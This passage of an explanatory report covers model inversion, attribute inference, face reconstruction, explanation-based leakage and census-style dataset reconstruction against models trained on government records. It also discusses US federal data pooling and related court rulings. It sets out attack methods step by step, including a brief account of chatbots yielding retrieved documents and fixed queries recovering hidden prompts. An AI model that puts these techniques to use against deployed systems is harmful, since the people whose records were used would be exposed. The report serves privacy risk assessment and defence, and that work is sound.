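# Model inversion and training-data extraction attacks on models trained on government data

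## Government records in trained models and how they can leak

Model inversion and training-data extraction attacks recover information about the records used to train a machine-learning model. Without opening the original database, an attacker can either send inputs to the trained model and study its answers, or obtain the model's files and work backwards from the numbers in them. Computer scientists have tried these attacks mainly on commercial and academic models, but the same methods apply equally to models that government agencies train on tax returns, benefit claims, hospital records, immigration files or intelligence reports.

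Outsiders can rarely test an agency's own model, so most published experiments use public stand-ins such as census extracts, court records and hospital research data. A successful attack on a stand-in shows that one kind of model can leak one kind of record. Whether an agency's own system leaks depends on its data, how it was trained and who has access to it.

### A benefits agency's risk model

A benefits agency that wants to spot overpayments might have a table of 50,000 past claims. Each row gives a claimant's age, household size, rent and declared earnings, whether the agency has a disability on file, and whether investigators later found an overpayment. Each row is a training record. In other systems, a training record may be a document or an image. One person can have several records, so someone who claimed four times has four rows in this table.

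The agency chooses a type of model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, writes such a model as f(x, θ), where x holds the facts about one case and θ holds the parameters. For each claim the formula returns a confidence score, here the estimated probability of an overpayment. Training is a search for parameters that make the scores fit the known outcomes. The software starts from arbitrary parameters, scores the rows, measures how wrong the scores are, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it tries to minimise

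L(θ) = ℓ(f(x₁, θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂, θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(x₅₀₀₀₀, θ), y₅₀₀₀₀)

where yᵢ is the outcome in row i and ℓ is the penalty for a bad score. Afterwards the agency can lock the table away. New claims go in and scores come out.

Every row adds a term to that sum, so every row affects the parameters. Most rows shift them in the same direction as thousands of similar rows, so no single claimant has much effect. Suppose the table has only one widowed fisherman of 34 with five children, and investigators found that the agency had overpaid him. A model might score him at 0.10, based on other fishermen and other large families. A formula with only six parameters cannot fit exceptions and will stay near that figure. A large neural network or a deep decision tree can reduce its total error by treating him as a special case and scoring him at 0.90. His name appears nowhere in the model's files, but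 someone who knows his circumstances and sees the unusual score has reason to suspect that his claim was in the table, and to guess what its last column held. This is memorisation, in which a model stores details of a particular record beyond the patterns that the population shares.

Memorisation comes partly from bad practice. Oualha attributes the success of one family of attacks mainly to overfitting, where a model follows its training rows too closely, and adds that models tend to memorise rare or unique classes. But careful engineering may not remove all memorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites theoretical work by Feldman showing that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best achievable accuracy. This plausibly matters for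 models trained on caseloads with many unusual households.

### Goals, access and prior knowledge

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. Four of its privacy goals concern the contents of individual records, and the table applies them to the benefits agency. The last row assumes that the agency also trained a language model on caseworkers' notes, because a risk score contains no text.

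| Goal | What the attacker learns | Access that attacks have used | What the attacker already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | One missing fact about a known person: does this claimant have a disability on file? | Scores or labels for the record with each possible value filled in; weights, if available | Most of the person's other fields, sometimes including the outcome |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data: did this person claim? | Scores in most attacks; labels only in a stricter version; weights in others | The full candidate record, and often similar records for training comparison models |
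| Dataset reconstruction | Many or all of the rows | Weights or internal structure; large sets of published statistics | Sometimes just the columns and their possible values; in one demanding version, every row except the target |
| Training-data extraction | Passages that the language model repeats from the notes | Generated text; permission to fine-tune the model makes it easier | Sometimes nothing, though the opening words of a note help |

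Access matters because people who work with the same system see different amounts of it. A caseworker may see only a label, "review" or "pay". A manager's dashboard may show the score behind the label, which carries more information because scores of 0.55 and 0.90 both produce "review". Both have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. A contractor who maintains the system may hold the weights themselves, which is white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more strictly, for an attacker who also knows the training data, because they want to test defences against a worst case. They call everything in between "gray-box", including the access of an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

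These levels are not fully separate. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build an imitation of the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as often a step towards attacks that require knowledge of the model's internals, which the attacker can try once the imitation is good enough. An agency that withholds its model's weights therefore still has to consider how many queries it answers.

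Researchers do not agree on what to call some of these attacks. Oualha treats "model inversion" as another name for data reconstruction. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for attacks that recover a representative of a class, such as a typical face for a given label, and they note that such an attack cannot directly reconstruct the training data. The narrower usage helps readers avoid mistaking a realistic composite of everyone the benefits model scores as high-risk for an actual claimant's row. Here it is most useful to define model inversion as working back from a model's outputs or parameters to hidden attributes or representative inputs, and dataset reconstruction as recovering the actual rows.

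Dataset reconstruction began with statistics, before the current interest in AI. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* covers it among other attacks that start from seemingly innocuous releases. Dinur and Nissim first showed how to recover individuals' data from enough aggregate answers. Of the four goals in the table, reconstruction has the clearest precedent inside a government. The US Census Bureau ran a large study of the risk on its own census data, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an agency publishes.

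The taxonomy also includes property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of claimants with a disability. This can embarrass an agency or reveal an enforcement priority, but it doesn't expose any particular person.

### The population baseline

A health department trains a model to predict diabetes from age, weight and symptoms. Someone enters a neighbour's symptoms, and the model correctly predicts diabetes. The model would have given the same answer if the neighbour had never visited a clinic, because it was built to learn the link between those symptoms and the disease, which holds across the population. The prediction therefore does not leak the neighbour's diagnosis.

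The population baseline is what an attacker could infer about a person if that person's record had not been in the training data. Leakage of the record is whatever the attacker gains on top:

leakage = P(correct guess | model trained with the record) − P(correct guess | model trained without it)

Suppose an attacker correctly guesses the disability field for 80% of the claimants in the benefits table. If the attacker does equally well on claimants whom the agency left out of training, the attack has revealed only the table's general patterns. If accuracy on those left out is only 62%, the other 18 points come from training on the claimants' records. The right baseline is accuracy on the claimants left out, not chance, because when nine in ten claimants have no disability on file, someone without the model can answer "none" every time and be right 90% of the time. Averages can also miss individual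 leaks, since a difference near zero across 50,000 claimants can hide one claimant whose record the model reveals.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares attribute inference attacks with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from what is known about the population. It found that most of the attacks were doing imputation, and that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data. The main privacy risk came from what the model revealed about the population its training records came from. This comparison undermines much of the early evidence on attribute inference.

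The same paper reports an objection from the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who held that a model which improves guesses about individuals is a privacy risk even for people whose records were not used to train it. He has a point, because an insurer that uses a public health model to guess an applicant's illness may harm that applicant whether or not the model was trained on their record. However, removing someone's record, or limiting its influence on training, protects against leakage of that record but not against inference from population patterns. An agency worried about such inference has to ask whether it should build or release the model at all.

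### Database breaches and documents in the prompt

Government records have leaked for decades in ways that don't involve models. In the breach that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human-resources agency, disclosed in 2015, intruders copied stored records containing information on more than 22 million people. The copies were as complete as the originals. An attack on a trained model usually yields less complete data, and the attacker may be unsure which guesses are right. However, an agency may guard its claims database closely while sending a model trained on it to a vendor, a partner agency or every local office. Deleting a row from the database later also does not delete its effect on the model.

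Chatbots add another source of confusion because they can reveal files that the model may never have trained on. Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant files from a document store and adds them to the prompt when a user asks a question. Vassilev and colleagues note that users can sometimes get database rows or the text of a PDF just by asking, even where the designers meant the model to give only a general summary. They also cite an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

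When a person's case file appears on someone else's screen, the agency needs to know whether the model retrieved the file from a document store or memorised it during training, because the remedy differs. Staff can stop a retrieval leak the same day by correcting the permissions or removing the file from the store. If the model memorised the file, disconnecting the store does not stop the leak. A simple check is to ask again with no documents attached, though a failure to reproduce the text does not prove that the model never memorised it.

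### The pooling of US federal data

What a model can reveal about a person depends first on what its training table holds. In the United States, this has been a political and legal dispute since 20 March 2025, when Trump (2025) issued Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. Trump presented data sharing between agencies as a way to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud, and directed agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), this includes consolidating records across agencies, and the government must also have access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even where a third party holds the database. In December 2025, Representative Houchin introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025) in the U.S. House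 of Representatives to put the order into statute.

The best-known body carrying out this policy was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led. Musk argued for joining the data because the government's greatest exposure to fraud lay in databases that "don't talk to each other". His argument has some merit, since only someone who can see both records can catch a claimant who reports one income to the tax authority and another to a benefits office.

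Critics answer that keeping the databases separate protected the records. Schneier (2025), in *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, compared separate databases to offices with separate keys, and said that after consolidation one stolen key opens every room. The watchdog group POGO argued that the order runs against good security practice and serves deportation more than efficiency. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) called the project an expansion of surveillance and doubted that it would save money. When DOGE introduced anti-fraud checks on telephone claims at the Social Security Administration, they marked two of 110,000 claims as probably fraudulent, while retirement claims took 25% longer to process. Those results come from one tool and are weak evidence about what joined data could find. *Privacy under siege* also noted that the Privacy Act of 1974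 restricts disclosure without consent but lets agencies define "routine uses" of their records, so an administration that published the proper notices might be able to build a central database lawfully.

The courts have mostly dealt with cases in which plaintiffs allege that the government did not follow the rules. One concerned SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system for checking immigration status. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how the system changed in 2025. A state can now submit names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers in bulk. DHS forwards them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own files and returns match results and indicators of citizenship, death and foreign birth. If the state supplied only part of a number and the record matches, DHS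 receives the full nine digits for its own records. The system links records across agencies on a very large scale by comparing fields, and no step in that description trains a model.

Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*, reported for NPR that several states ran their whole voter lists through the new version of SAVE, which wrongly marked some foreign-born citizens as possible noncitizens. A district judge ruled the system unlawful on 22 June 2026. On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling during the government's appeal and ordered a faster schedule. Judge Katsas dissented. According to Smith (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders*, Katsas reasoned that SAVE was returning information about people the states had already identified and was not giving the states Social Security numbers.

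On 9 October, the same district judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting, analysing and distributing voters' personal information. The government appealed a week later. On 2 November, Sooknanan declined to put that decision on hold (*Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

In New York, Judge Denise Cote ruled on 20 October 2026 that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE staff broad access to personnel records. She found violations of two provisions, one on disclosure between agencies and one on security, according to Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. OPM had already withdrawn the access, and Cote left the remedy for later. The plaintiffs want DOGE staff to delete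 any copies they still hold (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026). The government maintains that the court need do nothing more (The Dispute Index, *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules*, 2026). A proposed class action by federal employees is also going ahead in Washington (Law360, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*).

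The government also won a Supreme Court order in June 2025 that let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that fraud reviews normally start with anonymised data, and with no more of it than an analyst needs.

### Documented and alleged training

None of this establishes that anyone trained a model on the pooled records, though pooling them makes training easier. A White House spokesperson confirmed to *The Atlantic* that DOGE was combining data from several agencies but, according to Brookings, did not respond to questions about which data DOGE had or how it would protect them.

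Schneier went further and told Congress that DOGE employees had taken agency data "in order to, in part, train AI systems". He named no resulting model. His closest example was a planned Internal Revenue Service tool that would use AI to manage access to tax data, which would not require training on tax returns. He also warned that training creates a permanent record and that AI tools can return their training data. That is possible, but the fisherman and the diabetes model show why it is not a general rule. No agency appears to have publicly denied the allegation. In their reported statements on the SAVE ruling, DHS and the Justice Department defended checks on voters' citizenship and did not mention training (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, Associated Press).

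Some cases outside the consolidation programme are better documented. NIST built a small database of tattoo images, which several agencies received to train software to recognise tattoos associated with gangs. In England, researchers trained a model called Foresight on National Health Service records. The Pentagon plans to train models on classified data.

The uncertainty about DOGE matters for the OPM case because even if the plaintiffs win the deletion of every stray copy, any model already trained on one will remain unchanged. Before a court could order a person's record removed from such a model, it would have to know the model exists. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the exact way to remove the record is to retrain the model without it, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version.

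## Inferring hidden attributes and reconstructing faces from predictions

Attribute inference uses a model's predictions to fill in one missing fact about a person, such as a disability or a genetic variant. A related attack starts with a person's name and reconstructs an image of their face. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues published early versions of both attacks in 2014 and 2015, and researchers still disagree about how much either reveals about training records.

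### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too much can cause bleeding and too little can lead to a stroke, so researchers have built models that predict the dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They often keep the patient data private but publish the model.

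The attacker in this study can run the model and knows the patient's actual stable dose, along with some other facts about the patient. The attacker also knows how common each value of each field is and how large the model's errors usually are, which papers commonly report. VKORC1 has three possible genotypes, and the attack works through them:

1. Fix everything known about the patient.
2. Fill in one genotype and run the model to get a predicted dose.
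3. Compare the prediction with the patient's real dose. The closer they are, the better that genotype fits.
4. Multiply the fit by how common the genotype is.
5. Repeat for the other genotypes and choose the one with the highest result.

In symbols, the attacker picks the value v that maximises

P(v) × P(y | f(x, v))

where y is the known outcome, x holds the known facts and f(x, v) is the model's prediction with v filled in. If other fields are also unknown, the attacker runs every combination of their values and adds up the results for each genotype.

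The same calculation works on the benefits agency's risk model. Suppose 10% of claimants have a disability on file, and the attacker knows that investigators found an overpayment on a particular claim. With the disability field set to "yes", the model gives an overpayment a probability of 0.9. With the field set to "no", it gives 0.2. Then

P(disability | overpayment) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

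The probability that the person has a disability has risen from one in ten to one in three, which may be enough for someone choosing whom to investigate or harass. The attacker's best guess is still "no", so a test that counted only correct guesses would show no gain.

This calculation works whether or not the claimant's row was in the training table. The model returns 0.9 and 0.2 for anyone with the same known facts, so the answer is also one third for a person who first claimed a year after training ended. If the model had memorised the claimant's own row, it might give the overpayment a probability of only 0.02 when the disability field is wrongly set to "no". The answer would then be 0.09 / 0.108, or 83%. One third is the population baseline here, so only the rise from one third to 83% comes from the claimant's record.

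Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on warfarin patient records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries and released without names. These records stood in for hospital data that must stay private. The researchers trained a model on 2,644 patients and left another 853 out of the training data. The attack inferred the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model they trained directly on patient records to predict the genotype was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack.

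Neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate on CYP2C9 than always guessing the most common variant, which is right 75% of the time. According to *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), the method depends on a correlation between the hidden field and the model's output. That correlation is strong and well known for VKORC1. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, a review, reports that variants of this gene explain about 27% of the variance in stable dose.

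That is a fact about warfarin patients in general, so it also helps an attacker target patients outside the training data. The attack predicted VKORC1 only three percentage points more accurately for patients in the training data than for others. A gap persisted across 100 other splits of the data, so the model did leak some information about the patients it was trained on. But roughly 19 of the 22 percentage points the attack gained over guessing did not depend on the patient being in the training data.

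### Counts in a published decision tree

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) tried the method on decision trees in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, and it did poorly. A decision tree reaches a prediction by putting each case through a series of questions. The researchers downloaded two trees from BigML, a service where customers can train and share models. One was trained on data from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on data from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US attitudes, which included a question about watching pornographic films.

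The downloadable trees also listed how many training rows had followed each path. A tree's confidence scores come from those counts. The new attack finds every path consistent with the known facts about a person, weights each by its share of the training rows, and chooses the more probable answer to the sensitive question.

Every "yes" this attack returned was correct. In the steak survey, it identified 21.1% of the people who had admitted cheating, or 12 of about 57. In the General Social Survey, it found only 0.7% of those who had answered "yes", or about 20 of about 2,900. Without the counts, about 15% of the attack's "yes" guesses were wrong in the steak survey and about 60% were wrong in the General Social Survey.

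The researchers trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data to compare people in the training half with people outside it. Precision, the share of "yes" guesses that were right, was up to 70% higher for people in the training half. This is much stronger evidence of leakage from individual records than the warfarin result. Overall accuracy would not show this leakage, because the attack finds so few people. An agency that publishes a decision tree so that the public can inspect its rules should check whether the file includes these counts.

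### The objection that attackers are only filling in blanks

Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans found in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that most attribute inference attacks only impute from population patterns. They tested the attacks on a census dataset and Texas-100X, which contains 925,000 records from 441 Texas hospitals. They hid each person's gender, race or ethnicity. For comparison, they trained a neural network to fill in the hidden field from the others without access to the target model.

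Always guessing the most common value beat three of the four published or adapted attacks in three of the four tests. Only one attack consistently beat that guess. It multiplied the target model's confidence by the probability from imputation, and it was about as accurate as imputation alone.

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the losing methods and reported large improvements over earlier attacks. The attacker tries each possible value and checks whether the model then predicts the person's true outcome. If only one value gives the right outcome, the attacker chooses it. If every value does, the attacker chooses the one for which the model is most confident, and if none does, the one for which the model is least confident in its wrong prediction. Mehnaz and colleagues also built a version that uses only predicted labels and found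 that it worked about as well. Jayaraman and Evans reimplemented the confidence-based attack because no code was available, and found that it performed about as well as the original paper reported.

Mehnaz and colleagues published before the imputation objection was raised, so their paper does not answer it. They found that some groups in the training data, such as those defined by gender or race, could be more vulnerable than others, which overall accuracy does not show. This might happen because a model memorises more about small groups, or because the hidden field is easier to predict for some groups. Telling the two apart would take a separate imputation test for each group.

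Jayaraman and Evans also found that their objection has a limit, because imputation works well for attackers who already have plenty of similar records, and many do not. In a second experiment on the hospital data, each attacker picked the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic. The table gives the share of those patients who were Hispanic.

| Similar records the attacker already had | Imputation, no model | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
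|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The white-box attack finds units in the neural network whose activity tracks the hidden value and uses them to rank the targets. Access to the model roughly doubled the success of an attacker who had 50 records, but made no measurable difference to one who had 5,000. The model had learned the patterns of a large hospital population, which an attacker with only 50 records could not have worked out alone.

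Jayaraman argues in *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models* that this is a serious harm when the patterns are themselves private. Researchers often assume that population statistics are public, which is reasonable for a census but much less so for asylum applicants or people under investigation, whose records outsiders may be unable to sample. In those cases, the bottom row of the table may be a better guide than the top one. But the harm is hard to prevent without making the model useless, because the purpose of statistical machine learning is to capture such patterns, as Suri and Evans (2022) observe in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*.

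Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *On the (in)feasibility of attribute inference attacks on machine learning models*, they concluded that attribute inference fails wherever membership inference fails. Work in this line measures an attack's success by how much better it does on people in the training data than on people outside it, so a model that exposes everyone equally counts as leaking nothing. Jayaraman and Evans instead compare what an attacker can infer with the model and without it. The two findings are compatible, and an agency needs both figures. It needs the first to judge whether leaving out someone's record would protect them, and the second to judge whether releasing the model would help an attacker.

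The imputation objection does not refute the decision-tree result, because Jayaraman and Evans did not test an attack on path counts, and that attack worked far better on people in the training data than on people outside it. On present evidence, a simple model that reports only predictions mostly reveals population patterns, while a model whose files contain fine-grained counts of its training rows can reveal some of those rows' contents.

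### From a name to a face

An attacker can try every possible value of a gene with three variants, but a photograph has too many possible values for this to work. Even the small greyscale images in the 2015 study had about 10,300 pixels, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used confidence scores to guide the search.

They trained three face-recognition models on a public database of 40 people. For any picture, each model returned 40 scores, one for each name. The attacker starts with a blank image and a chosen name. At each step the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that name's score, and then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

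new image = old image + λ × ∇ₓ f_c(x)

Here f_c(x) is the score for name c and λ sets the size of the step. This procedure, gradient ascent, is like training except that it changes the input and keeps the parameters fixed. The attack stops when the score is high enough or has stopped improving.

Reconstructing a face took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model and between 11 and 21 minutes on the other two. To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers showed each one to paid online workers beside five real photographs. The workers could choose a match or say that the person was not there. For the simplest model, they answered correctly 75% of the time, and up to 87% when the person was among the five. Random guessing would have scored just under 20%. The two more complex models, which recognised faces more accurately, produced blurrier reconstructions that fewer workers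 could match.

The researchers took the targets' line-up photographs from pictures they had kept out of training. The workers were therefore recognising a person, and the test does not show that the attack recovered any particular training photograph. The attack recovered a class likeness, a picture representative of one label. In face recognition the label is one person, so the likeness is that person's face and not a composite of many people.

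These attacks used the model's weights (white-box access). An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly and observing the score, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. An attack done this way took about a minute on the simplest model, but the researchers estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days on each of the others. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed face unrecognisable. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

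### Searching among realistic faces

Gradient ascent does not force the result to look like a face. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of ten attacks, shows images from the 2015 method that resemble random noise, even though a second model assigned them to the intended class with confidence above 0.9. Larger networks assign high confidence to many such images, and the search easily ends at one.

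*The Secret Revealer*, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, got round this by adding outside knowledge of what faces look like. The attacker first trains an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a realistic face, G(z). The attacker then freezes it and searches for the z that maximises

f_c(G(z))

Every candidate is now a plausible face, and the attacker uses the target model's score to search for the one that most resembles the named person. Later attacks start using the target model before the search. One of them, PLGMI, uses the model to label each public photograph with the named person it most resembles, then trains a generator to produce faces for a given label.

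Because the generator has already learned to produce faces from public photographs, much of the detail in a convincing result may come from the people in those photographs. Wen and colleagues tested for this imputation problem by replacing the public photographs with a different collection of faces, and the generator-based attacks became only moderately worse. They also trained a model on celebrity photographs, some of which had a black square in one corner. Two of the attacks, including the one from *The Secret Revealer*, reproduced the square clearly. These attacks therefore recover some information from the target model, but a square that appears in many images is little evidence of how well they recover one person's features.

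None of the ten attacks reproduced its training images exactly. The usual measures of success are flawed, so it is hard to tell how close the better attacks came. A vague average of many faces can score well when pixels are compared, and noise can score well when a second model is used to identify the person. Wen and colleagues add a measure called coverage, the share of training photographs that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction. With PLGMI, coverage fell from 100% for a model trained on 1,000 photographs to between 14% and 19% for one trained on 20,000, depending on the similarity measure. Part of that fall results from how coverage is calculated. Each reconstruction is matched only to photographs of the same person, so anyone with a single photograph counts as covered however poor the likeness.

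Wen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare images directly. They chose 1,000 celebrity photographs and reconstructed each from six models trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 pictures. GPT-4o then picked the reconstruction closest to the original. For PLGMI, it chose the reconstruction from the model with the smallest training set for 325 photographs and from the one with the largest for 68. Over the same range, average memorisation fell from 1.0 to 0.3, measured by how much less often a model recognises a photograph correctly if that photograph is left out of training. The comparison favours the attacker, because the researchers first selected the reconstructions nearest to the real photographs, which someone without those photographs could not do. Still, it suggests that a reconstruction comes closest to an actual training photograph when the model was trained on few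 pictures and memorised them.

The problem was worse when the researchers trained a network on other people's faces first and then fine-tuned it on the target photographs. GPT-4o picked the reconstructions from the fine-tuned network about 98% of the time. Fine-tuning is a natural choice for an agency with a small collection of images.

An attacker can search for a person's face even when the system returns only a name, though Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart thought recovering a face this way would seem impossible. The attacker starts from a generated face that the system labels as the target, makes many small changes to it, and sees which ones lose the label. Moving the face in the opposite direction from those changes takes it further inside the set of images the system assigns to that person, where the likeness is usually better. This takes many more queries than a search that follows a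 score.

An attacker can also use model extraction to build an imitation of the target and then run white-box attacks on it, as Wen and colleagues did. The strongest attacks did worse on the imitation than with the real weights, and the gap widened on more complex images. An agency that shows only names, without scores, therefore makes face reconstruction harder but not impossible. Removing the scores may do less to protect attributes with few possible values, since the label-only attack by Mehnaz and colleagues worked well.

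### Identity, visa and arrest photographs

How far these results apply to a government system depends on its design. The experiments used models with a fixed list of people and a separate output for each. Large face-recognition systems usually use a network that converts any photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, then compare it with stored templates to find a match. Someone whose passport picture is stored in the system may never have been in the network's training data, and the system may not produce a score for each person that an attacker could try to increase. An intruder could also copy the stored templates, a separate risk that these experiments did not measure.

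The findings apply most directly to models that recognise a closed list of people, such as the staff of one building or a few hundred people on a watchlist. Official collections often hold only one or two photographs of each person, and Wen and colleagues got their closest reconstructions from the smallest training sets. But they used celebrity photographs, and nobody in these studies attacked a model trained on passport or visa photographs.

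The harm also depends on what else the attacker can find. A reconstructed face adds little risk for someone with hundreds of pictures on social media, but it could endanger an undercover officer or a protected witness. If the model was trained on arrest photographs, the labels may be more damaging than the faces, since anyone who can read the names in the model's files learns who was arrested without reconstructing anything. Replacing the names with numbers helps, but an attacker who recovers a good likeness could try to match it with named photographs elsewhere. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart also describe an attack that sharpens a blurred picture of someone in the training set, which could undo the blurring in a published police photograph.

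### Explanations of decisions

An agency that refuses a claim or a visa may owe the applicant an explanation. If a model contributed to the decision, software can produce one. It might list how much each fact raised or lowered the score, highlight the important parts of a photograph, or describe a small change that would have led to a different result. Each kind of explanation contains more information than the decision alone.

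*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used explanations in attacks. It separates two kinds of exposure that researchers had often grouped together. An explanation can help an attacker learn about the training records, and it can also reveal the query record, which is the applicant's details that the agency entered to get the decision.

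The query record is easiest to recover from Shapley values, a common way to divide a score among the fields that produced it. In a linear model, a field's Shapley value is the model's weight for that field multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the benefits model adds 0.002 to the risk score for every extra pound of weekly rent, and the average rent is £150. If an explanation shows that rent added 0.06 to a claimant's score, dividing 0.06 by 0.002 puts their rent £30 above the average, at £180. Anyone who has the explanation and knows the weight and the average can calculate the exact rent.

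More complex models do not allow such an exact calculation, but an attacker can learn an approximate one. In a study by Luo and colleagues that the review covers, the attacker submitted invented cases to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM and used the resulting explanations to learn how explanations relate to inputs. The attacker could then estimate another customer's details from that customer's explanation, even if the customer was not in the training data. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the fields that mattered most to the decision were the easiest to recover.

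Leaving a sensitive field out of a model does not fully prevent attackers from inferring it. Duddu and Boutet, also in the review, inferred race and sex from explanations of a model's predictions even when the model had never received either field, because other fields were correlated with them. Across four datasets, guesses based on explanations were better than those based on predictions.

The evidence on training records is more mixed. An explanation that recommends a change, such as lower declared earnings, shows roughly how far an applicant is from the model's decision boundary, and that distance can differ between people in the training data and everyone else. A membership inference attack based on this distance reached an AUC of 0.679 on one set of home-loan applications but was close to guessing on several versions of two other datasets. Some of the larger reported gains also have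 other causes. When one team removed the explanations from its attack, much of the improvement over older methods remained, because the attack also chose its queries better. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with the same attacker making the same queries without the explanation.

A letter that tells applicants about their own case exposes their details only if someone else obtains it, for instance from a breached mailbox, a shared screenshot or a contractor's file store. A short letter in plain language usually reveals less than the full list of numerical contributions behind it, which an agency may keep for audits long after sending the letter. Methods that limit what a model memorises do not help, because the applicant's details come from the explanation and may never have been in the training data. The agency has to restrict access to stored explanations as it does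 to the claims themselves.

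## Rebuilding a table of records from a decision-tree model

Someone who has the files of a trained decision-tree model can sometimes rebuild the whole table of records it was trained on, without already knowing anything about the people in it. This method, called dataset reconstruction, comes from official statistics, where researchers first used it on published totals.

### Totals as equations

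Suppose a benefits office will not say whether a particular claimant has a disability, but will say how many people in a group do. Let a, b and c stand for three claimants, with 1 for a disability on file and 0 for none. The office reports one disability between the first two claimants and two between the last two:

a + b = 1

b + c = 2

Each private value can only be 0 or 1, so the two totals are enough to work out that a is 0 and b and c are both 1.

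Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that this works on large tables, even if the office's answers are inexact. Their attacker knows who is in the table and wants to recover one yes-or-no column. In a table of n people, an attacker who asks for that column's total in enough random groups can recover nearly every value, provided the error in each total stays well below √n. For 10,000 claimants √n is 100, so rounding each total to the nearest five would protect almost nobody. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) conclude more generally that if a statistical agency's release accurately answers arbitrarily many questions, it is mathematically equivalent to publishing the confidential data.

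### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses, some with only one resident. The Bureau had first swapped some households' records between areas to protect their privacy. It still treated the swapped records as confidential but assumed that totals computed from them were safe to publish.

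Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of whom worked or had worked at the Bureau, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). Their simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table gives that person's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Combining them produces a full record that appears in none of the tables. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, the same cross-checking leaves only one possible set of 16 records.

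For the whole country, the researchers wrote every statistic in 34 of the 180 published sets of tables as an equation in the unknown records, then used commercial software to find whole-number solutions. This produced about 309 million records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these, 46.6% matched the original census responses on all five fields. The match rate rose to 91.9% when the researchers counted any age in the right band as correct, because the block tables mostly give adults' ages in bands of a few years.

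### How much of it was guesswork

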